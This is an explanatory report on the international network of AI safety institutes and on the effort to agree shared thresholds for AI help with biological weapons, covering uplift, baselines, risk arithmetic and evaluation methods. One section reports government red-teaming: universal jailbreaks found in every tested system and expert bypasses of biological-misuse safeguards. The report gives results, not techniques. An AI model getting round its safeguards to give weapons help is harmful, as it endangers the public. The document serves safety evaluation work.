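# The international network of AI safety institutes and shared biological risk thresholds

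## The institutes, their Network and what a biological threshold is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. In November 2024, ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which they still cooperate. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, though its members mostly call it the Network.

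Among other dangers, the institutes test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. A biological threshold is a stated point at which a model's help with biological harm calls for extra safeguards or a halt. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they wanted to agree on thresholds for severe risks, including biological weapons. As of October 2026, the Network has not published a biological threshold. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to run one family of tests and expressly leaves out how to interpret the results.

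### What an AI safety institute does

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers. They work on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy in general. Their central activity is evaluation, in which testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do, for example in cyberattacks or in chemical and biological misuse. Their research, standards work and cooperation with other governments and with companies build on this testing.

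The first of these institutes grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI systems. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In the declaration they signed at the summit, governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one started with about $10 million and a dozen staff. Japan set up its own in February 2024. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later.

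These bodies test and advise rather than regulate, partly because of how they began. The British institute started as a research task force. The American one sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency whose AI standards companies adopt voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues defend this arrangement. They argue that AI affects every sector and that the agencies already overseeing those sectors are better placed to handle most of the effects, but that the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a specialist body to keep up.

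Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that an institute can find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. The company also decides whether the institute sees the model at all. A pre-deployment test, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, therefore usually depends on the developer's goodwill, and an institute that criticises a developer too sharply may lose its access.

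The EU's AI Office represents the EU in the Network and does much of what an institute does but, unlike the other members, it also enforces the EU's AI law. Testing models for biological misuse is different from holding a biosecurity mandate, which is a formal duty, given by law or government, to prevent or control biological threats. Britain, for instance, now has an AI Biosecurity Lab that is separate from UK AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the lab in October.

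### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network and the idea of shared thresholds date from the same week but come from two different documents. The Network is based on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU signed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 and the UK government published that day. According to an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the statement's main use was to give the institutes common concepts and common, or at least compatible, ways of testing. Both were missing at the time. Specialists did not agree on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, or on what counts as red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

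A day later a larger group signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. In it, they committed to agreeing collectively on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. India signed the statement, but China did not. According to the law firm Freshfields, the governments aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

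So 27 governments and the EU were responsible for agreeing on thresholds, while the technical network had a smaller membership, and nobody formally linked the two. The Network's members signed a mission statement at their launch meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) summarises its four parts as research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Research meant working with the scientific community and sharing findings, testing meant developing common best practice, and inclusion meant helping more countries to take part. The mission did not include setting a threshold. Guidance came closest, because it committed the members to shared approaches to interpreting test results, and a threshold is a rule for interpreting a result.

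At the San Francisco meeting, the US institute launched a task force to test models for national security risks, including chemical and biological ones. It chaired the Network at first, but its partners in the task force were US bodies, including the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. The Network members' first joint test instead covered general knowledge, performance in several languages and made-up answers.

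### Who belongs, and what the new name changed

The ten members are the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The list was the same in July 2026, when UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported on a meeting in Seoul. Kenya joined without having signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy signed it but have no seat other than the EU's. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to found its own institute.

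China and India are not members. China has a body with a similar name, the Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that it had few links to the government and had published little about its work. India's government announced an institute in January 2025, but the ministry in charge advertised for a director only in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece from that autumn, said the institute was still not working.

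The change of name came out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The stated purpose was now to build trust in AI, and so encourage its adoption, through better measurement. The US government had a different emphasis, though neither government mentioned thresholds. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that support innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

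The Network's published work since then fits the new name. In February 2026 it listed eight areas of consensus, all about good method, such as stating a test's aim in advance and reporting uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists whether evaluations should use risk models at all as an open question, and this matters more for biology. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants objected that many tests, such as public benchmarks, measure ability without any claim about harm. That is a fair point about benchmarks in general, but a biological threshold needs a risk model, because without one there is no reason to set it at one score rather than another.

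The guidance of July 2026 is narrower still. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) does the grading. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance leaves out, including expert assessment of a model's abilities and studies of how much a model helps people, both of which are important in biology. NAAIMES leaves room for later publications on these, but its members have said they will turn next to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In the series of posts around the guidance, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses the word "threshold", but for the general question of whether an application is fit and safe to deploy.

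### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and knowledge boundaries

People use "threshold" for different things, and much confusion about biological risk comes from mixing them up.

A *capability threshold* is defined by what a model can do or help someone do. One example is "the model enables people with no laboratory training to plan a dangerous biological project as well as trained biologists can." Testers can check this, at least in principle, by giving people a harmless stand-in for the task and seeing how well they do.

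A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, such as "the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack must stay below 1 in 5,000." Testing a model cannot show by itself whether the threshold is met, because the risk also depends on how many people would attempt such an attack and what stands in their way. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of a serious attempt in a given year is 1 in 10, and that an attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 without AI and 1 time in 100 with a certain model's full help. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then 1 in 10,000 without the model and 1 in 1,000 with it, which is above the threshold. If safeguards stop nine out of ten attackers from getting the model's help, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,300, just below the threshold, even though the model is equally capable.

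Read strictly, the "risk thresholds" that ministers asked for in Seoul were capability thresholds combined with a judgement about severity. Their example was a model that could meaningfully help someone get a weapon, which is a capability, and they wanted to judge it as if no mitigations were in place.

A *knowledge boundary* is a rule for which biological information a model should not hold or give out. For example, a model may be allowed to explain how vaccines work and how diseases spread, but not to give laboratory instructions for producing a dangerous organism. A developer can apply such a rule by leaving that information out of the training data or by training the model to refuse.

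A model can cross a capability threshold even if nobody has drawn a knowledge boundary. Suppose a developer runs the test in the first example, and the untrained people who use the model do as well as the biologists. The model has crossed the threshold, but the testers measured only how well people did. They didn't have to decide which facts the model ought not to know, and they can't tell from the score which of its answers made the difference. Perhaps every fact came from an ordinary textbook and the model helped by choosing the right ones and spotting mistakes, in which case a list of forbidden facts would have stopped very little. A weak model may also recite a sentence that crosses a knowledge boundary without making its user any more able to do harm. A developer therefore couldn't use an agreement on capability thresholds to decide what to remove from a model, or an agreed list of restricted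 information to show that a model is safe.

### Uplift and the baseline

Most attempts to state a biological capability threshold are based on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, who use uplift to mean that people perform better than they would with internet-only resources.

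The *baseline* is the human or no-AI performance with which testers compare a model's result. Suppose 40 out of 100 beginners complete a task with a new model, against 10 out of 100 with the internet alone (these numbers are again made up). The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of four. If the baseline is instead last year's model, with which 35 out of 100 succeed, the uplift shrinks to 5 points. And if unaided experts succeed 60 times out of 100, the beginners with the new model are still well short of expert level. All three comparisons are correct, so two institutes could run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold because their rules used different baselines.

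*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. NAAIMES warns that testers who do too little of it may underestimate what the model can do. A test is *saturated* when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### Why governments want a shared line

The practical case for shared thresholds is that people in dozens of countries use the same model, but no common rule defines when it is too dangerous. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the large companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Each company writes its own framework, so one may set its threshold at help for beginners and another at help for trained scientists. The same model could then need strict safeguards under the first company's rules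 and none under the second's, and a government would have trouble comparing the two companies' assurances.

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough for biology and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Countries outside the Network also worry that they may have to live with standards that others wrote and that they cannot test, a concern raised in the Indian opinion piece.

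A serious objection to shared thresholds is that how much risk to accept is a political decision, as Wählisch says of AI institutes generally, and there is no obvious reason why Kenya and the United States should decide it the same way. This objection is much stronger against a common risk threshold than against a common capability threshold with an agreed baseline, which would let governments describe a model in the same terms while each decides what to do about it.

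## Writing the threshold: from a feared harm to a line that can be tested

Nobody can test a model against the fear that "AI could help someone cause a pandemic." To turn that fear into a capability threshold, the people writing the threshold have to decide whom the model would be helping, with what kind of threat, how much harm would have to follow, what they will compare the model with, and how sure they must be before they act.

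AI companies have been making these decisions since 2023, so their policies are the closest thing to a first draft of a shared threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original idea was an if-then commitment, under which a company must bring in stricter safeguards if a model can do a certain thing, such as assist in creating dangerous weapons.

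In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how three leading developers word their thresholds and tried to derive a common floor. This would be a minimum that every company had to meet, measured in a shared way, though any company could be stricter. The paper is a preprint from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research and has not been peer reviewed.

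### What the developers have written

The table below uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, because the company has changed the policy since the April version that Anterola and colleagues quote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it complies with Californian and European law, but still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. That may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Google DeepMind wording comes from the September 2025 version of its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

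| Threshold | Who gets help | Kind of threat | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not novel | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" | Known | No size stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | None stated |
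| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work alone | Novel, in the expert's case | "Highly dangerous" | None stated |

Anterola and colleagues sort possible attackers into four levels: a novice, someone with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with a laboratory, and a state programme. Novices matter because they are numerous and because their initial chance of success is so low that a model could raise it a lot. Experts are few but start much closer to success. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources instead of their training, which Anterola and colleagues take to imply about the same level of expertise as the other companies' novices. That reading is generous, since a rich amateur would rank above a poorly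 funded biologist by resources but below them by training.

Whether a threshold covers known or novel threats affects both the potential harm and the testing. Existing treatments may not work against a novel threat. Examiners can check a model's help with a known threat against what scientists already know, but they have no reference answers for a threat that nobody has made.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows how much the exact words matter. In April 2026 it applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that month that many existing models already gave significant help if the words were read literally, and that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May to track that risk better.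 A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, for the whole project from design to use. The new threshold is neither simply stricter nor simply looser than the old one, because it requires much more help from the model but less harm, with damage on the scale of COVID-19 now enough.

"Catastrophic" and "severe" are hard to test against without a number. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. But Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any legal definition. The law's threshold of 50 people is also far below the toll of a pandemic. Anterola and colleagues set their floor at mass-casualty attacks because the companies' wording is about those, and they accept that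 this floor would miss smaller attacks that the law already covers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie a baseline to a past year, which lets testers detect gains that build up over several models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 beginners succeed at a test task without AI, and that three successive models raise this to 15, 22 and 33. Each model raises the success rate by a factor of about 1.5, so none would cross a threshold set at double the previous rate, even though beginners now succeed more than three times as often as they did at the start. The drawbacks of a fixed baseline are that testers have to recreate the tools of an earlier year, and that the result shows what AI as a whole has added, while a company deciding on a release may want to know what its own model adds to those already on the market.

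The last choice is how much certainty to require. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and testers estimate that a model multiplies that chance by between 1.2 and 2.6, with a best guess of 1.8. An institute that acts on its best guess would let the model through, while one that wants to be confident the model is below the threshold would call for safeguards. None of the thresholds in the table specifies which approach to take. In practice, OpenAI has leaned towards caution, treating GPT-5 as having reached High without "definitive evidence" that it had. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that their safeguards keep the risk down once a model crosses a threshold, but says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed. It also recommends that countries which regulate AI harmonise their standards of evidence. That would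 help at least as much as common wording, because two governments could adopt the same wording and still disagree about the model in this example.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the companies already mean roughly the same thing at the lower level, namely substantial help for people with limited skills or means. The upper level is harder to harmonise because Google DeepMind has no equivalent and OpenAI has not shown in its published tests how it would decide that a model is Critical. Even at the lower level, the companies agree only in wording, and Anterola and colleagues would rather base a floor on something measurable.

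### Attempts, chance of success and harm

For this they use a method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI published in 2025. It starts from a specific scenario and estimates the harm to expect in an average year, first without AI and then with it:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, there is one serious attempt every ten years, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.005 × 10,000, or 5 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, since a successful attack would happen about once every 2,000 years. If a model raises the chance of success to 0.9%, the expected harm rises to 9 deaths a year, and the model accounts for 4 of them.

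A model could raise any of the three terms. For biology, Anterola and colleagues work out only the chance of success, because AI affects it most directly and testers could in principle measure it. That is a sensible place to start, but it omits AI's effect on the number of attempts, which rises if people who would never have tried begin to think they could succeed. In the formula, doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as doubling the chance of success.

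Anterola and colleagues also adjust the result for access by multiplying it by a factor. The factor is 1 for a model anyone can use through the company's servers and lower for one only vetted customers can use. It can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

### Why better information only goes so far

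An attacker has to get through several stages, and failing at any one of them ends the attempt. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. That condition matters because abilities tend to go together, so someone who has managed one practical stage is more likely than most people to manage the next.

Anterola and colleagues use six stages, but three abstract ones (information, materials and hands-on skill) are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers are again invented.

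| Case | Information | Materials | Skill | Chance of success | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.8 times |
| One bottleneck eased | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 3 times |
| Help at every stage | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.1% | 16 times |

Raising the information stage from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the overall chance less than raising materials from 0.1 to 0.3. Even perfect information would only double the overall chance, from 0.5% to 1%, so a model could answer every written biology question correctly and still not take a novice past a threshold of "more than double". This is the main reason to be sceptical of inferring danger from a high score on a knowledge test.

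The reassurance holds only while models help mainly with information. Anterola and colleagues point out that AI tools for biological design and for automating laboratory work are starting to turn practical barriers into informational ones. The studies they cite show separate capabilities, and none shows a complete attack. They still conclude that the reassurance is temporary and somebody has to keep checking it. Modest help at every stage adds up to far more than excellent help at one stage, as the last row of the table shows.

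An expert team with chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 succeeds 9% of the time. Perfect information raises that to 10%, which is only 1.1 times as high. But the gain is one percentage point, compared with 0.4 for the novice with better information. A threshold written as a ratio could therefore be crossed in the novice's case but not the expert's, while one written in percentage points could be crossed only in the expert's. For this reason, the actor and the measure of uplift have to be chosen together.

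### More than one way through a stage

The example so far has only one route through each stage. Anterola and colleagues argue that an attacker may have several routes at two of their six stages. The chance of getting through such a stage is 1 minus the chance that every route fails.

Suppose there are three routes through the materials stage, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the chance of getting through is about 0.27. The chance of overall success without any help from AI is then 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.1, or about 1.4%. An analyst who assumed a single route would underestimate this chance by a factor of almost three.

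Information also helps an attacker more when there are several routes. Suppose the attacker knew of only one route and the model points out the other two. The chance of getting through the materials stage rises from 0.1 to 0.27, even though no route has become easier. If the model also raises the chance of getting through the information stage to 0.9, overall success reaches about 2.4%, nearly five times the original 0.5%. With a single route, better information could at most have doubled it. Safeguards are also less effective when there are several routes. Blocking one of three lowers the chance at the materials stage only from 0.27 to 0.19, whereas blocking a sole route would end the attempt.

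These figures are at the high end because they assume that the attacker can try every route and that failing on one does not make failure on the next more likely. Real attackers have limited time and money, and someone who fails on one route for lack of skill will probably struggle on the others too. Anterola and colleagues leave experts to judge how freely one route can replace another, and suspect that the answer depends on the attacker.

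### Why there is no common biological floor yet

A floor needs a test that can show when a model has reached it. Anterola and colleagues want such a test to be unsaturated, widely accepted (which for them includes independent teams repeating it) and full-chain, meaning that it covers every stage. They think a simulated 32-step attack on a company network comes close to meeting these criteria for cyberattacks. They propose that any model that can complete all 32 steps within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards.

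Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that meets all three conditions. Models already score near the maximum on some of the written question sets about planning. Harder tests of practical knowledge still leave room for improvement but cover only part of the chain. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model come closest to covering the whole chain, but only Anthropic runs the ones that Anterola and colleagues consider, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

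They therefore describe what a floor would look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and give a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw many combinations from those ranges and calculate the overall uplift for each. A model would reach the floor if the uplift at the 90th percentile exceeded a figure agreed in advance, such as a doubling. This is a cautious standard of certainty, because only one simulation in ten would need to exceed that figure.

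Anterola and colleagues add that the uplift must come mainly from the practical bottlenecks. Otherwise, a model could reach the floor through gains in information that hardly change the chance of success. This requirement makes sense in the simple version of the example but is harder to apply when there are several routes. If a model tells someone about two more ways to get materials, the experts would have to decide whether this is help with information or with materials, and the model might reach the floor under one answer but not the other.

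### Estimates that no past attack can confirm

One can object that this is all still guesswork, even with a formula. For cyberattacks, researchers can use records of breaches and losses to correct bad estimates. For biology, as Anterola and colleagues themselves say, none of the three terms is observable. There have been too few sophisticated attacks to count attempts, nobody has observed how often the full chain succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates and attach ranges to them, but they can't check them against observed outcomes.

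The errors also multiply. If each of the three stage estimates in the example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 0.06% to 4%, so the 0.5% estimate is too uncertain to base a decision on.

Anterola and colleagues reply that the exercise still shows what to measure next, which is how much models help at the practical stages. The lack of evidence on this is a bigger problem than differences in the companies' wording. They want a standard procedure for collecting expert estimates, with panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them as well as general biosecurity experts. RAND, a research organisation, and others already use expert judgement in this area, but nobody has published estimates that cover each stage of the chain, have a clear baseline and are accepted across companies. A consortium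 led by the research group FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI law.

The reply is a good defence of the method, but not of any particular number it produces. Estimates of uplift are safer to rely on than estimates of total risk because they depend only on the stages that the model affects, and testers can study some of those with harmless stand-ins. In the example, better information multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 whether the chance of passing the materials stage is 0.1 or 0.01, because that stage is the same with and without the model and cancels out. An estimate of total risk depends on every factor, including how many people will try.

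### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are the more principled kind of threshold because they specify directly how much harm is too much. Safety regulators in other industries rely on them. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But the paper argues that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model.

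They recommend that a company or regulator first state how much risk it would accept. It would then model how AI could lead to the harm, and use that model to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability would become the threshold, and day-to-day decisions would be based mainly on it. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

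In the previous section's invented example, the risk threshold was a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and the chance of a serious attempt in a given year was 1 in 10. To stay within that threshold, an attempt must have no more than a 1 in 500 chance of success. Without AI, the chance is 1 in 1,000. If there are no safeguards, the capability threshold should therefore be the ability to double an attempt's chance of success. Testers can look for that ability without making a new estimate of how many terrorists there are.

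The same numbers show why Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, a model could multiply the chance of success by 20 before the risk reached the limit. If it is 1 in 2, the risk is already over the limit without any AI, and no capability threshold could bring it back under. Nobody knows which figure is right, so a government that calculated its threshold mechanically would get a doubling, a twentyfold increase or no answer, depending on its guess about the chance of an attempt.

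If a low risk estimate allows a release, a company also has an incentive to produce low estimates. But a company that has stated a limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk it is running is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make both arguments, and their compromise keeps most of the benefit of stating a limit while reducing the damage that biased estimates can do. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improve. They also think regulators have the best claim to set the thresholds, because someone has to weigh harms against benefits on behalf of the public and decide how to handle uncertainty.

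### From a capability threshold to a knowledge boundary

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer might want to remove dangerous knowledge from it, or keep that knowledge out of the next model. The threshold does not show which knowledge that is, so the developer would first need to link the uplift to particular content. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5% by tripling the chance at the hands-on stage, deleting texts about planning would do little to reduce that uplift. To find out which content matters, the developer could train versions of the model without certain kinds of text and repeat the same test with each. If novices did just as well with one of these versions, either the missing text had not made the difference or the model had worked out its content from the remaining text.

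The developer would then need a rule for sorting documents, precise enough that two reviewers would usually agree. Sorting by topic would remove a lot of ordinary medicine along with the dangerous material. Sorting by level of detail would be more selective but would require a judgement about every passage. Missing dangerous documents and removing harmless ones both do harm. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 dangerous documents and 10 million harmless ones about biology, and a filter removes 95% of the dangerous documents and 1% of the harmless ones. It leaves 50 dangerous documents in and takes 100,000 harmless ones out. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, because a capability threshold doesn't specify how much useful knowledge is worth giving up.

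Timing is another difficulty, because testers measure uplift on a trained model, but a developer has to filter the data before training. A test result can therefore guide data filtering for the next model or an attempt to remove knowledge from the current one. After a removal, testers would have to check that the knowledge was gone and that a user could not restore it with some further training. A model that can search the web may also look up information it was not trained on, so the boundary would have to cover its tools and answers as well as its training data.

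A developer willing to use a broad rule can restrict training content without any of this. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written for models behind the frontier, requires that developers do not specially train them on chemical or biological data such as biological sequences. The models must also meet separate limits on general ability and test scores. The data rule is easy to apply because it covers a whole category of data, but for the same reason it does not restrict the ordinary textbooks and papers from which a general-purpose model learns most of its biology.

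A more precise boundary would be harder for governments to share. They can publish a capability threshold in full, but a detailed list of information a model must not have would point readers to the dangerous information. Institutes that agreed on such a list would have to keep at least part of it secret, so outside researchers could not check whether it was too broad or too narrow.

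## Measuring whether a model crosses the threshold

If governments agreed on the last section's example threshold, a model that doubles a novice's chance of success, someone would have to measure whether a given model does that. The available tests range from exam questions that software can mark in minutes to trials in which beginners spend a summer in a laboratory. Tests that are closer to real work cost more and cover fewer models, so most of the evidence comes from the least realistic tests.

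Results currently depend on the type of test. Models from mid-2025 far more than doubled beginners' success on written and computer-based tasks. The largest laboratory trial used models of the same generation, and its result was compatible with both no effect and a doubling.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability thresholds call for tests of what a model can do without its safeguards, because a low score with the safeguards on may only mean that the model refused. Separate safeguard tests measure how much work it takes to get past a model's refusals and filters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals as zero when it ran models alone on one virology test, so those scores reflect both what the models could do and how often they refused. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance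 in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, separates results on what models can do from results on how well their safeguards hold. It brings together two years of government testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). In every system they tested, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The answers they extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released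 six months later. The difference shows that safeguards improved, but not which model knew more biology. In data from a public hacking competition, the institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants who used models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure does not support so strong a conclusion. The participants were answering benchmark questions, many of which a student might reasonably ask, and a filter that allows an exam question about virology has not necessarily failed.

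### Questions about knowledge and troubleshooting

The simplest biological test is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%.

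Troubleshooting questions, which describe a failed experiment and ask how to fix it, are closer to laboratory practice. The institute's experts scored 44% on the biological ones. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best model scored roughly 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' score. Another version includes photographs like those a confused beginner might take. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models did not overtake them until mid-2025.

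The best-known public example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical virology problems. Each question offers several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone who guessed at five statements would get them all right 1 time in 32, so low scores are normal. Zhang and colleagues report that experts scored 22% and novices with only the internet scored 5%. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by a member of Hong's trial team (2026).

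Writing good questions and recruiting experts to answer them is expensive, but testers do it only once, and testing each new model after that costs little. The UK institute usually repeats each task ten times per model. It has tested more than 30 systems since 2023, though not all with every method.

The expert baseline is of limited use for judging whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that outscores virologists on written questions may still not help a beginner, who has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these questions in technical language that a beginner would not use. Applying the formula from the last section also requires converting the score into a change in the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues include that conversion in their method, with benchmark scores as indicators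 of capability, but further question-answering tests cannot show whether the conversion is right.

### Tasks that the model carries out on a computer

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools such as web search and specialist software. In one of the UK institute's tasks, the model has to design a piece of DNA on a computer. In the easy version, it receives the database references for the sequences it needs, and in the hard version it has to work out which sequences to look for. By late 2025, models could find the sequences even from high-level instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, sometimes because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

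The institute also asks models to write full laboratory protocols. It grades them out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check that the grades were meaningful, which few other written tests have done.

These tasks are more informative than questions because they show where a model gets stuck. If it fails only at the last step, testers know which improvement to watch for. But the tasks take longer to build, need more computing to run, and are harder to grade. The institute uses other AI models for much of the grading and describes checking those graders as a significant part of its work. The human baselines are also weaker. For the DNA task, the institute reports models' success over time without a human score for comparison,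 although it estimates that AI help could cut the work from weeks to days. A model that completes such a task produces a file or a text, and somebody would still have to do the physical work.

### People with and without a model

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it measures how much the model helps, which is what the threshold is about. The UK institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

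The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean a success rate 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If 50% had succeeded, the rate with the model would be 82%, or only 1.6 times as high. The institute doesn't give the underlying rates, so its result could be more or less than a doubling of the success rate.

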